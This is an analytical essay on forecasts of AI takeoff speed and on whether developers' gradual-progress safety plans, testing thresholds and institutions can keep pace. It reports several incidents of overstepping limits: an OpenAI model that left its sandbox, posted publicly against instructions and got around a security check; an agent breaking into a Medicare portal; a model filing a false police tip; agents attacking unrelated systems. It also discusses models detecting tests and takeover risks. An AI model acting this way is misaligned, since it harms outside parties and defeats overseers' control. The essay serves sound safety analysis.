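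The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within a week. It focuses on when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

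Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line predicted a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, as did extending Anthropic's figures on the share of its research done by AI. Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The full model, restricted to cases in which AI had already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, gave a median of February 2027.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. If the acceleration at Anthropic is closer to 1.4 than 1.9, several of the dates would all move later. Lifland and colleagues also wrote that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors. Their previous model had made the new result look very unlikely, so there is little reason to trust that model's February date.

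Christiano's change is more striking because he was the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff. In a November 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. By this he meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. He put the risk of AI taking over within that year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

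He also told Patel that slowing down partway through would be risky. Leading companies do not protect their systems well enough, so if one held back a dangerous model, somebody might steal it or the methods for building it. He doubted that the companies' risk assessments and governance were mature enough for them to notice trouble and respond to it. He now worries most about the response premise.

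### Reasons to expect less

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam accepts that AI helps to improve AI but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He argues that companies have needed exponentially more resources just to keep improving AI at the same pace, so they may need AI's help to avoid slowing down. If a laboratory doubles its research output but its problems become twice as hard, its progress does not speed up.

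In September, Naam cited the lack of any visible acceleration as evidence, a point that METR's assessment has since weakened. His main argument still holds, because progress can speed up without sustaining itself. But his estimate that the loop has a fifth or a tenth of the necessary strength is below the bottom of Tadepalli's 95% intervals. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the question needs better data.

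Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also doubts that better software alone will be enough to cause an explosion. He gives a 10% to 20% chance that it will do so in the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he explains to Patel that an explosion needs more than AI that helps with research. AI would have to find many tenfold improvements in how it uses the same chips and data before it ran out of improvements to find. He thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that it would.

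Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that society needs a plan in either case. A town with a 15% chance of a catastrophic flood in the next three years would build defences. Erdil also made forecasts that people can soon check. He expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and to control robots that do simple jobs such as folding laundry at about human speed.

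Narayanan questions the effects of the feedback loop more than its strength. Even if AI improved itself, firms would still have to reorganise and regulators to approve new products. AI research, like software engineering, also involves more than writing code. METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, but researchers also have to decide which questions are worth asking.

But the feedback loop needs very little adoption. A new medical tool needs adoption by thousands of hospitals, while a research tool at Anthropic needs adoption only by the company's researchers, who built it and use it every day. The obstacles Narayanan describes could therefore slow AI's effect on hospitals, schools and courts for decades without slowing AI research at all. They would protect jobs such as nursing better than they would protect people from an AI that its developer could not control.

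Progress might also level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models up to November 2025. Growth on such a curve is fastest at the midpoint and then slows towards a ceiling. The fitted midpoint was June 2025, so on this view the fastest growth was already over.

A curve of this shape levels off at twice its midpoint height. The best models of mid-2025 had time horizons of about two hours, which implies a ceiling of roughly four. The paper appeared in February 2026, the same month as Claude Opus 4.6, and even the bottom of METR's confidence interval for that model was above four hours. The fitted curve was wrong almost immediately, but Ge and colleagues had said they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

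Their wider argument is harder to dismiss. They suggest that recent progress came from two S-curves, one for the basic language model and another for training it to reason step by step. Total progress looked steady because the second took over as the first was slowing. If they are right, continued growth depends on somebody finding a third method in time, which a trend line can't predict. In a second analysis, treating the two curves separately, they put the midpoint of the reasoning curve in June 2026. METR found no slowdown at Anthropic by October, but a few months is too short a period to rule one out.

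### Whether a continuous takeoff can still be too fast

Christiano's new forecast does not strictly contradict his old one. He always gave a fast takeoff a substantial chance, and he now gives superintelligence only about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year. But its arrival that soon would be hard to reconcile with the world he described in 2018, which weaker AI would already have transformed.

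OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $100 billion a year by July 2026, which is less than 0.1% of world output. Revenue understates what AI produces, since many customers get more value than they pay for. Even so, if AI output started from that level and tripled every year, as in the example above, it would take more than six years to match human output. At that rate, superintelligence by the end of 2027 would come long before the economic transformation that was supposed to give warning of it.

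Such a takeoff could count as fast or slow under the 2018 definition, depending on how quickly output grew afterwards. Suppose world output grew by 3% a year from 2025 to 2027. To complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2028, it would have to grow by 83% in 2028 alone. If it doubled within that year instead, the takeoff would be fast. If new factories and power stations took several years to build, output might double over four years first, and the takeoff would count as slow even though people had lost control of AI at the start.

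Christiano's definition is based on the economy, so it can miss the moment that matters most for safety. The continuity premise, which concerns capabilities, can miss it too. METR's main estimate is of a change in the rate of progress, which does not require a sudden jump in capabilities. At 1.9 times the old rate, an institution that takes two years to respond faces progress that would previously have taken almost four years, even if each new model is only slightly better than the last.

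Christiano had allowed for this in 2018, when he wrote that even a slow takeoff would last only a few years and that people could easily fail to handle it unless they prepared. He also expected them to see it coming, because AI would be visibly transforming the world. But a finance ministry that waited for growth of 19% a year before treating AI as urgent could still have growth of about 3% when superintelligence arrived.

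## AI safety plans that depend on gradual progress

AI companies need warning even more than a finance ministry does. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all plan to find and fix the faults in each model, and use what they learn to make the next one safe. This works only if each model resembles the one before it and there is enough time between them to make the fixes.

### What the three developers assume

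OpenAI's approach is iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of slightly stronger AI systems to learn from how each is used. It tried an early form of this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so in February it released only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

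During those nine months, OpenAI's partners studied what the model could do. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But two computer science graduates had released their own copy of the full model in August, so OpenAI controlled the timing for only about six months.

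In its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued for deploying weaker systems first so that nobody would have only "one shot to get it right". It said a gradual transition would give people time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write regulations. OpenAI also argued that starting sooner could make the takeoff slower, because there would be less unused computing power available when a breakthrough came. That argument has weakened as OpenAI and its partners have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to new data centres. Even if the transition started slowly, OpenAI expected its final stages, when mistakes would be most dangerous, to go quickly.

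By 2025 OpenAI was stating the continuity premise outright. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company explains that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a single discontinuous moment, but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI bases iterative deployment on this view, but it is more careful about the transfer premise, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

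Google DeepMind has defined its assumption of gradual progress most precisely. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah, Alex Irpan and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually. As evidence, they note that large jumps have been uncommon in other technologies and that AI's average performance over many tasks has improved fairly predictably with computing power. If they are right, they can test their safety methods on each generation of models and find out which of their other assumptions fail.

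This assumption doesn't limit how much can change in a month. If AI increased a laboratory's research effort tenfold in that time by doing much of the work, capabilities could rise sharply without violating the assumption. Shah and colleagues take this possibility seriously and want AI to do more of the safety research, so that it speeds up too. That helps only if people can trust the AI doing the research.

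In its 2024 Frontier Safety Framework, DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months' worth of further training. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of its AI research thresholds as not reached.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. The tests were meant to give warning while a model still needed a sixfold increase in effective compute to reach a dangerous capability. In 2024, after one round of tests finished three days late, Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months so that its staff would not have to rush. It also admitted that it could not confidently predict the size of the safety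 buffer. In effect, it relied on progress being gradual instead, judging the risk minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving "more smoothly with scale".

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if it was far enough below a threshold or already had the required safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has thresholds but no longer sets fixed steps of capability for testing. Anthropic instead promises a risk report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. (Misalignment means that an AI pursues aims its developer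 did not intend.)

Either of two conditions meets the threshold for automated AI research. The first is that AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", in which AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is contributing to it, and seems likely to speed up further. For example, if effective compute used to grow 9-fold in a year, it would now have to grow about 81-fold.

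At that threshold, Anthropic plans much stronger security, complete logs of its AI development and outside review of its risk reports. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap are not hard commitments. The company recommends stricter measures for the whole industry than it plans for itself, arguing that if one developer paused alone, less careful competitors would set the pace.

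### What a jump does to each step

The learning loop has four steps, and a jump in capabilities can break any of them: release a model, observe what goes wrong, repair it, and build the next model.

When developers release a model, they count on it being weak enough, or having few enough users, that they can correct mistakes. After a jump in capability, the first users may already be able to do serious harm. A developer can shut down an online service but cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Harm can also come before release, as when models broke into outside companies' systems during testing in 2026.

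Observation works best when problems first appear in a mild form. They may not if capabilities jump, as they did for the developer whose models went from passing 10% of hacking tasks to passing 90%. The tests may also be too easy. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5 in June using 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly because of extra information from Anthropic. The tests alone might not have revealed a model far ahead of the trend.

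Some repairs do not get faster as AI improves. Engineers may need months to secure a data centre against foreign intelligence services, however capable the model running there is. Developers also need to know whether a repair has worked, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could make a failed repair look successful.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues from experience with earlier models that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its current ones. This argument assumes that what the company learned from the earlier models still applies. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", and that models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

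Faster progress weakens the last step less, because each model can still resemble the one before. It mainly leaves less time to observe and fix problems.

### How a safety margin runs out

Suppose a developer tests its models every six months, and the tests raise an alarm when a model is within a year of a dangerous capability at the normal rate of progress. In the best case, a model reaches that point on the day of a test, and in the worst case, it falls just short at one test and isn't checked again for six months. The table shows how long the developer then has to put safeguards in place.

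| Speed of progress | Normal progress covered between tests | Time left with lucky timing | Time left with unlucky timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Doubled | 12 months | 6 months | None |
| Quadrupled | 24 months | 3 months | None; already dangerous for 3 months |

With unlucky timing, the developer has M/r − T months left, where M is the margin in months of normal progress, r is the speed of progress relative to normal, and T is the number of months between tests. At 1.9 times the normal speed, which is METR's main estimate for Anthropic, this developer would have about ten days.

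Testing more often would help only up to a point. Even if the developer tested every day, progress at four times the normal speed would use up the margin in three months, so safeguards that take six months to build would still be late. To keep six months of working time with the original test interval, the developer would need a margin of four years of normal progress. It would then have to start expensive preparations in response to a model that seemed nowhere near dangerous.

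Now suppose progress runs at the normal speed, but one new model arrives 18 months ahead of the trend. If the previous model was just short of the alarm at its last test, the new one could already be past the dangerous level. The developer can still catch the problem by testing the new model before anyone uses it. But the developer will have no safeguards ready, so it must either hold the model back or use it without them.

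Anthropic's 2023 rule dealt with part of this problem because it measured the interval between tests in effective compute as well as months. The fourfold increase that triggers a new test takes about seven and a half months if effective compute grows 9-fold a year, and less than four months if it grows 81-fold. The current policy's extra analyses could have a similar effect, but they happen only if Anthropic notices the improvement and judges the model "significantly more capable".

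### When the loop worked

The best evidence for learning from deployment comes from a model that OpenAI built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened after the company gave some of its staff access to the model, which had disproved a famous geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős.

Earlier models had usually stopped at a barrier, but this one kept looking for a way past it. In one case it got out of its restricted environment and posted its work on a public website, although it was instructed to post only on an internal channel. In another it got around a security check through a series of steps that might each have looked acceptable alone. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, partly because they were designed for models that worked on shorter tasks.

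OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures it had observed. It found that its models followed instructions less well as a task went on, so it trained this model to remember instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can stop the model. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious evasion in several weeks.

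Theory alone would probably not have produced these tests. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so developers also need limited, monitored use and the ability to pause. This is a strong argument against relying only on pre-deployment tests, although the evidence is OpenAI's own account and includes few figures.

The loop also had favourable conditions. Few people had access, the failures did little damage, and the model's reasoning openly described its evasion of the security check. A model that concealed its plans would have been much harder to catch. OpenAI quickly withdrew the unauthorised post, but other researchers had already seen the technique and used it to set new records on a public benchmark. This was harmless because the technique was a method for training small language models, but a post with instructions for making a weapon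 would be dangerous even if it were withdrawn as quickly.

### Continuous is not the same as slow

*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, a staff objection published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that "continuous" usually means only that progress follows its past trend. OpenAI seems to use the word in its 2025 page to suggest that change will be manageable. Yet OpenAI also expects AI to begin transforming the world within a few years, and says the result will probably differ more from today than today does from the 1500s. People could predict such a change correctly and still be unable to cope with it.

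The MIRI writer also objects that OpenAI has reversed the burden of proof. OpenAI hopes that more capable AI will help solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims people intend, but it admits that nobody has proved this will work. No one knows whether AI will be able to solve alignment before it is able to cause a catastrophe. The writer argues that scientific uncertainty is a reason not to run an experiment that might kill everyone.

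OpenAI answers that developers cannot work out every future problem from theory and have to test their ideas on real systems. It also says it may restrict a risky model to trusted users or secure settings, or release only the tools the model develops. Its experience with the long-running model supports that answer for systems whose mistakes people can correct, but offers much less support for building a system that could cause an irreversible disaster the first time it fails. The MIRI writer is also right that smooth progress could still be too fast for OpenAI to fix problems in time.

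### What GPT-2 proved

OpenAI used GPT-2 as its example of how developers behave when they expect AI to advance in sudden jumps. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, publicly disputed this in March 2025. He said the release was fully consistent with iterative deployment because OpenAI had published larger versions step by step and shared what it learned. He denied that a belief in sudden progress had motivated any of it.

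Brundage also argued that the harmless results do not show the caution was unreasonable, because nobody knew in early 2019 how people would use the model. He feared that OpenAI was now treating concerns as alarmist unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, which would be a dangerous attitude towards more advanced systems.

Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, defends the staged release of GPT-2, arguing that the model was a large enough advance that OpenAI had reason to test its effects while it could still halt the release. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment under current conditions, but only if developers use it partly to learn when to stop. He also thinks developers can responsibly move faster when they keep control of a model than when they let anyone download it.

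Brundage's account of the history is more convincing than OpenAI's, although OpenAI could say in its defence that staged releases have drawbacks. Honest users have to wait, outside researchers cannot study a model they do not have, and nine months was long enough for others to copy GPT-2. OpenAI appears to have moved slightly towards Brundage's account. The page Mowshowitz quoted described the caution as "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power, while the current version calls it "outsized" and adds that OpenAI only "initially" withheld the model.

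The episode matters because it shows that caution need not depend on whether a developer expects sudden jumps in progress. A developer that expects perfectly smooth progress still has good reason to release a model in stages if it does not know what the model can do.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, objected more fundamentally to the premise that safety methods transfer from earlier models to more powerful ones in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's capabilities suddenly begin to work well in many new fields but its good behaviour does not carry over. Methods that kept earlier models safe would then fail just as the model became powerful enough for the failure to matter.

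Soares's main reason is that an AI gets corrective feedback from the world on its false beliefs but not on its unwanted goals. If it misunderstands physics, its bridges will fall down, which gives it reason to improve its physics, but a bridge can stand even if the AI that built it wants the wrong thing. The AI's skills can therefore improve in every new field it enters while its goals stay as training left them.

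He compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, which gave humans a liking for sex and an unusual ability to reason. People later used that ability to reach the Moon, which nothing in their evolutionary past had prepared them for. But they did not adopt the goal of having as many descendants as possible, and they invented contraception.

In *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model* (2022), Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at DeepMind divided the "sharp left turn" prediction into three claims: AI capabilities will generalise to many fields, existing alignment methods will fail during that transition, and people will be unable to intervene to prevent it. They treated a sudden transition as an optional part of the prediction. An AI's safety training could stop working even if its abilities broadened steadily over two years,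 so gradual progress does not guarantee that safety methods will transfer to more capable systems.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope disputes the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). For most of human evolution, people passed on very little of what they learned, because genes carry almost none of it. Once people could teach their children through language and culture, knowledge accumulated far faster than genes could change. Pope argues that this removed a bottleneck peculiar to evolution, and that AI development has no similar bottleneck whose removal would cause a sudden leap, because developers already train models directly on accumulated human knowledge.

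Pope's reply weakens the argument that the change will be sudden more than the argument that alignment will fail to transfer. OpenAI's long-running model partly supports Soares, since its persistence made it better at hard problems and worse at staying within its limits. But further training reduced the problem, and OpenAI did not have to choose between a capable model and an obedient one. Soares could answer that he was describing more capable AI that people could no longer correct. That prediction is hard to test safely, and a developer cannot rule it out by pointing to problems it has already fixed.

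### A threshold that Anthropic may have missed

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is an example of how hard thresholds are to notice. The report, published on 14 August, covered models up to 15 July. On 5 November, 16 weeks after that July cutoff, METR reported that those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, though the risk was still low. At twice the old rate of progress, 16 weeks brings more progress than seven months did before.

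No jump in capabilities was necessary. METR had judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend only a month before the July date. The difficulty was mostly in measurement, as Anthropic had anticipated. In February, the company wrote that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached an earlier version of the research threshold, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's models had by then reached the top of most of the company's tests of independent work. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the August report kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with less conviction.

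A threshold based on acceleration is particularly hard to apply on time because Anthropic has to compare current progress with what it would have expected without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe directly. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's own staff disagreed on how much of the acceleration came from AI. Mowshowitz reports that by November, Cotra thought the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed, based on METR's findings and her reading of the policy.

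The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it, so if the company notices late, the required review comes late too. Anthropic did give METR extensive access before it had to, which is the main reason the public learned about the problem in November.

An early warning threshold is supposed to come well before the danger. Late detection used up part of the safety margin, but some apparently remained in July, so calling this a failure of the whole system would be too harsh. Whether enough remained depends on how fast the next models improved, which is hard for outsiders to judge because of the redactions.

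A second METR review is less reassuring. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk from misalignment was low. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not that Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent one. The next jump in capability could remove that protection, and steady progress will eventually remove it too.

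Developers can also be slow to notice problems that have nothing to do with capability. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons, which affected conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had the filters and knew why it needed them, but it took eleven months to discover that they were not running everywhere.

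Anthropic has started trying to control the speed of AI progress instead of taking it as given. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still opposes stopping AI development, but argues that developers must "slow down enough to navigate it safely" and proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic also plans to have a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

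For the developer in the worked example, slowing progress from double the normal speed back to normal would restore the full six months. The pause that Anthropic announced on 30 November does less. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it applies to the general release of new advanced models. This gives safety staff time before the public gets a new model, but it does not by itself slow the research that models are already doing inside the company.

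## Whether institutions use the time that gradual change gives them

Slower change gives companies and governments more time, but they often fail to use it. The technology scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known explanation for this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

### Collingridge's dilemma

While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow", according to a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). A city in 1910 could easily have kept cars out of its centre, but few people foresaw the smog. By 1960 the smog was well known, but millions of families lived in suburbs they could leave only by car.

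Slow change does not remove this dilemma, because people learn about a technology by using it, and using it also makes them depend on it. Suppose the harm from a new appliance shows up only when a fifth of households own one, and a law then takes four years to pass. If ownership doubles every year, almost every household will have the appliance before the law takes effect. If it doubles every eight years, only about 28% will. Slow adoption prevents most of the growth during those four years, but the manufacturers, repairers and owners who will oppose the law are already there when the harm first appears, however long ownership took to reach a fifth of households.

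Slow change can also make a decision easier to put off. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes a related argument about fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely catch, and the people who profit from fishing press officials to err on the side of a larger catch. Fleets therefore overfish even where laws exist to stop them.

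The article nevertheless finds that industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well since Collingridge wrote. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they acted on exhaust fumes, but they then brought the problem under control, partly because scientists already understood the pollutants. Acting late counts as success only if the damage done in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. Nuclear power and aviation were harder to analyse, but a small number of competent organisations ran them and could build in several layers of protection.

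The most advanced AI also comes from a few companies, which should make it easier to control. But it fits the article's description of the hardest cases, which involve broad, loosely defined capabilities and risks that depend on how people respond to them.

Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to reverse, such as keeping alternatives available and preferring many small installations to a few huge ones. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) similarly proposes that public bodies agree in advance which AI capabilities or incidents should trigger stricter controls, and that they review their rules every three or six months. This would speed up their response, because officials would have argued about what to do before the evidence arrived. It would help less with harms that nobody had anticipated.

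### Losing influence by small steps

Collingridge assumed that the harm would eventually become obvious. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a harm that might not become obvious. They argue that small improvements in AI could cause people to permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government, even if no AI tried to seize power.

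The argument is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do people's work better or more cheaply, each organisation has a good reason to replace some of its people, and any that refuses may lose to its competitors. Strikes then lose their force, and governments have less reason to care what citizens want. These losses of influence also reinforce one another. A company that needs few workers can spend its profits on shaping laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier.

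Suppose a benefits office lets AI decide 5% of claims and raises the share by five percentage points a year. Each year the office compares the results with the previous year's and sees that decisions are quicker and complaints haven't increased, so it has no obvious reason to stop raising the share. After ten years AI decides more than half the claims, and many of the staff who could have judged whether it decides them well have retired.

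Critics reply that AI could protect people's influence if it faithfully served each of them. An AI adviser could warn a voter that a new law would weaken her rights and help her organise against it. This is a good answer to the worry that people would not notice what was happening, but a weaker answer to the loss of bargaining power, because an adviser cannot make an employer need a worker again.

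Some people can also keep influence without working. Pensioners in rich democracies own homes and savings, vote in large numbers and do well out of government budgets. But their societies still depend on other people's labour, so their example doesn't show that everyone could keep influence without working.

A gradual loss also leaves many chances to reverse it. Standard Oil controlled about 90% of American oil refining by around 1880, and the US government broke the company up in 1911. But that took three decades, and the economy needed the farmers, workers and small businesses who demanded it. Kulveit and colleagues give no date or threshold for judging their argument, so it is better treated as a description of how slow change could go wrong than as a forecast.

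### Event, notice and action in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how quickly companies and governments respond. In June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes's *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

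The Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. The table follows the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), with the date the news became public added at the end.

| Date | Days since the breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date |
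| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | 84 | Agency staff see the email |
| 15 September | 88 | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office learns of it |
| 24 September | 97 | The breach is public |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 97 days. At the 89-day doubling time METR measured for recent models, AI's time horizon would have nearly doubled before anyone in the Australian government knew. Part of the delay came because the breach was hard to notice, and OpenAI found it only when it went back over billions of test and training runs. OpenAI also took 29 days to send an email after recording the incident, which is harder to excuse.

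The government lost time too. OpenAI's message went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked daily, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Altman (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). His government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. Even if parliament passed that law on 1 January, the time horizon, growing at METR's rate, would have more than quadrupled since the breach.

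Anthropic was also slow. In July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. On 9 October, Anthropic publicly disclosed this and other unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which was a simple way to reduce the problem once it understood it.

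Both delays had minor consequences because the agents did little damage. Similar delays would matter far more if an agent could copy itself to other computers or disable a hospital, because an 83-day head start might be impossible to recover from.

Institutions responded much better to a discovery about encryption. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, also called for a rapid move, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #197*. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

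The two companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said the public faced no immediate threat. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed the discovery was real and agreed that there was no immediate threat, according to The Record. Anthropic and OpenAI also moved up their own adoption of the new standards to the first half of 2027.

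This time the people who found the problem told those who could act on it before announcing it, and a remedy already existed. The US standards agency had begun looking for replacement algorithms in 2016 to guard against quantum computers that nobody had yet built, and the first standards, published in 2024, also helped against this threat. But more than two years later many organisations had still not adopted them, so slow adoption was again part of the danger.

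The three cases suggest that how quickly institutions respond depends heavily on whether somebody is looking for problems. OpenAI and Anthropic learned of the cryptographic weaknesses because they were testing what their models could find. In the other two cases, the agents did something nobody had asked for, and staff found out weeks or months later. Slower AI progress would have made these delays matter less, but staff would not have noticed any sooner.

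### New rules in Europe and the United States

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and legislators added rules for general-purpose AI models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

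The lag from ChatGPT's launch was three years and eight months, shorter than for most of the internet laws described earlier. But at the doubling time METR measured for models since 2023, the time horizon would have grown about 1,200-fold in that period.

By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. The Next Web reported that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the EU's strong powers over models on sale do not extend to the testing stage, when several of the 2026 incidents happened.

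The United States acted faster but less forcefully. On 29 September, five days after the Medicare breach became public, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The White House has since set deadlines. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, four months after the signing. The EU can fine a company that refuses to cooperate, whereas the accord relies on companies keeping their word. The December deadline is also only for hiring auditors, so their findings may come later.

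### From expecting gradual progress to imposing it

If institutions cannot speed up much, the alternative is to slow AI down. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. OpenAI has also described "a closing window" for setting up safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it.

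Three months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that he thought the research feedback loop had sped up progress sharply since roughly the summer. The other was that a group of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The attack did minimal damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

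The best argument for slowing down now instead of earlier comes from Amodei. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He compares studying those problems in such models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show such behaviour, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. In Collingridge's terms, he thinks developers now know enough to act and can still do so.

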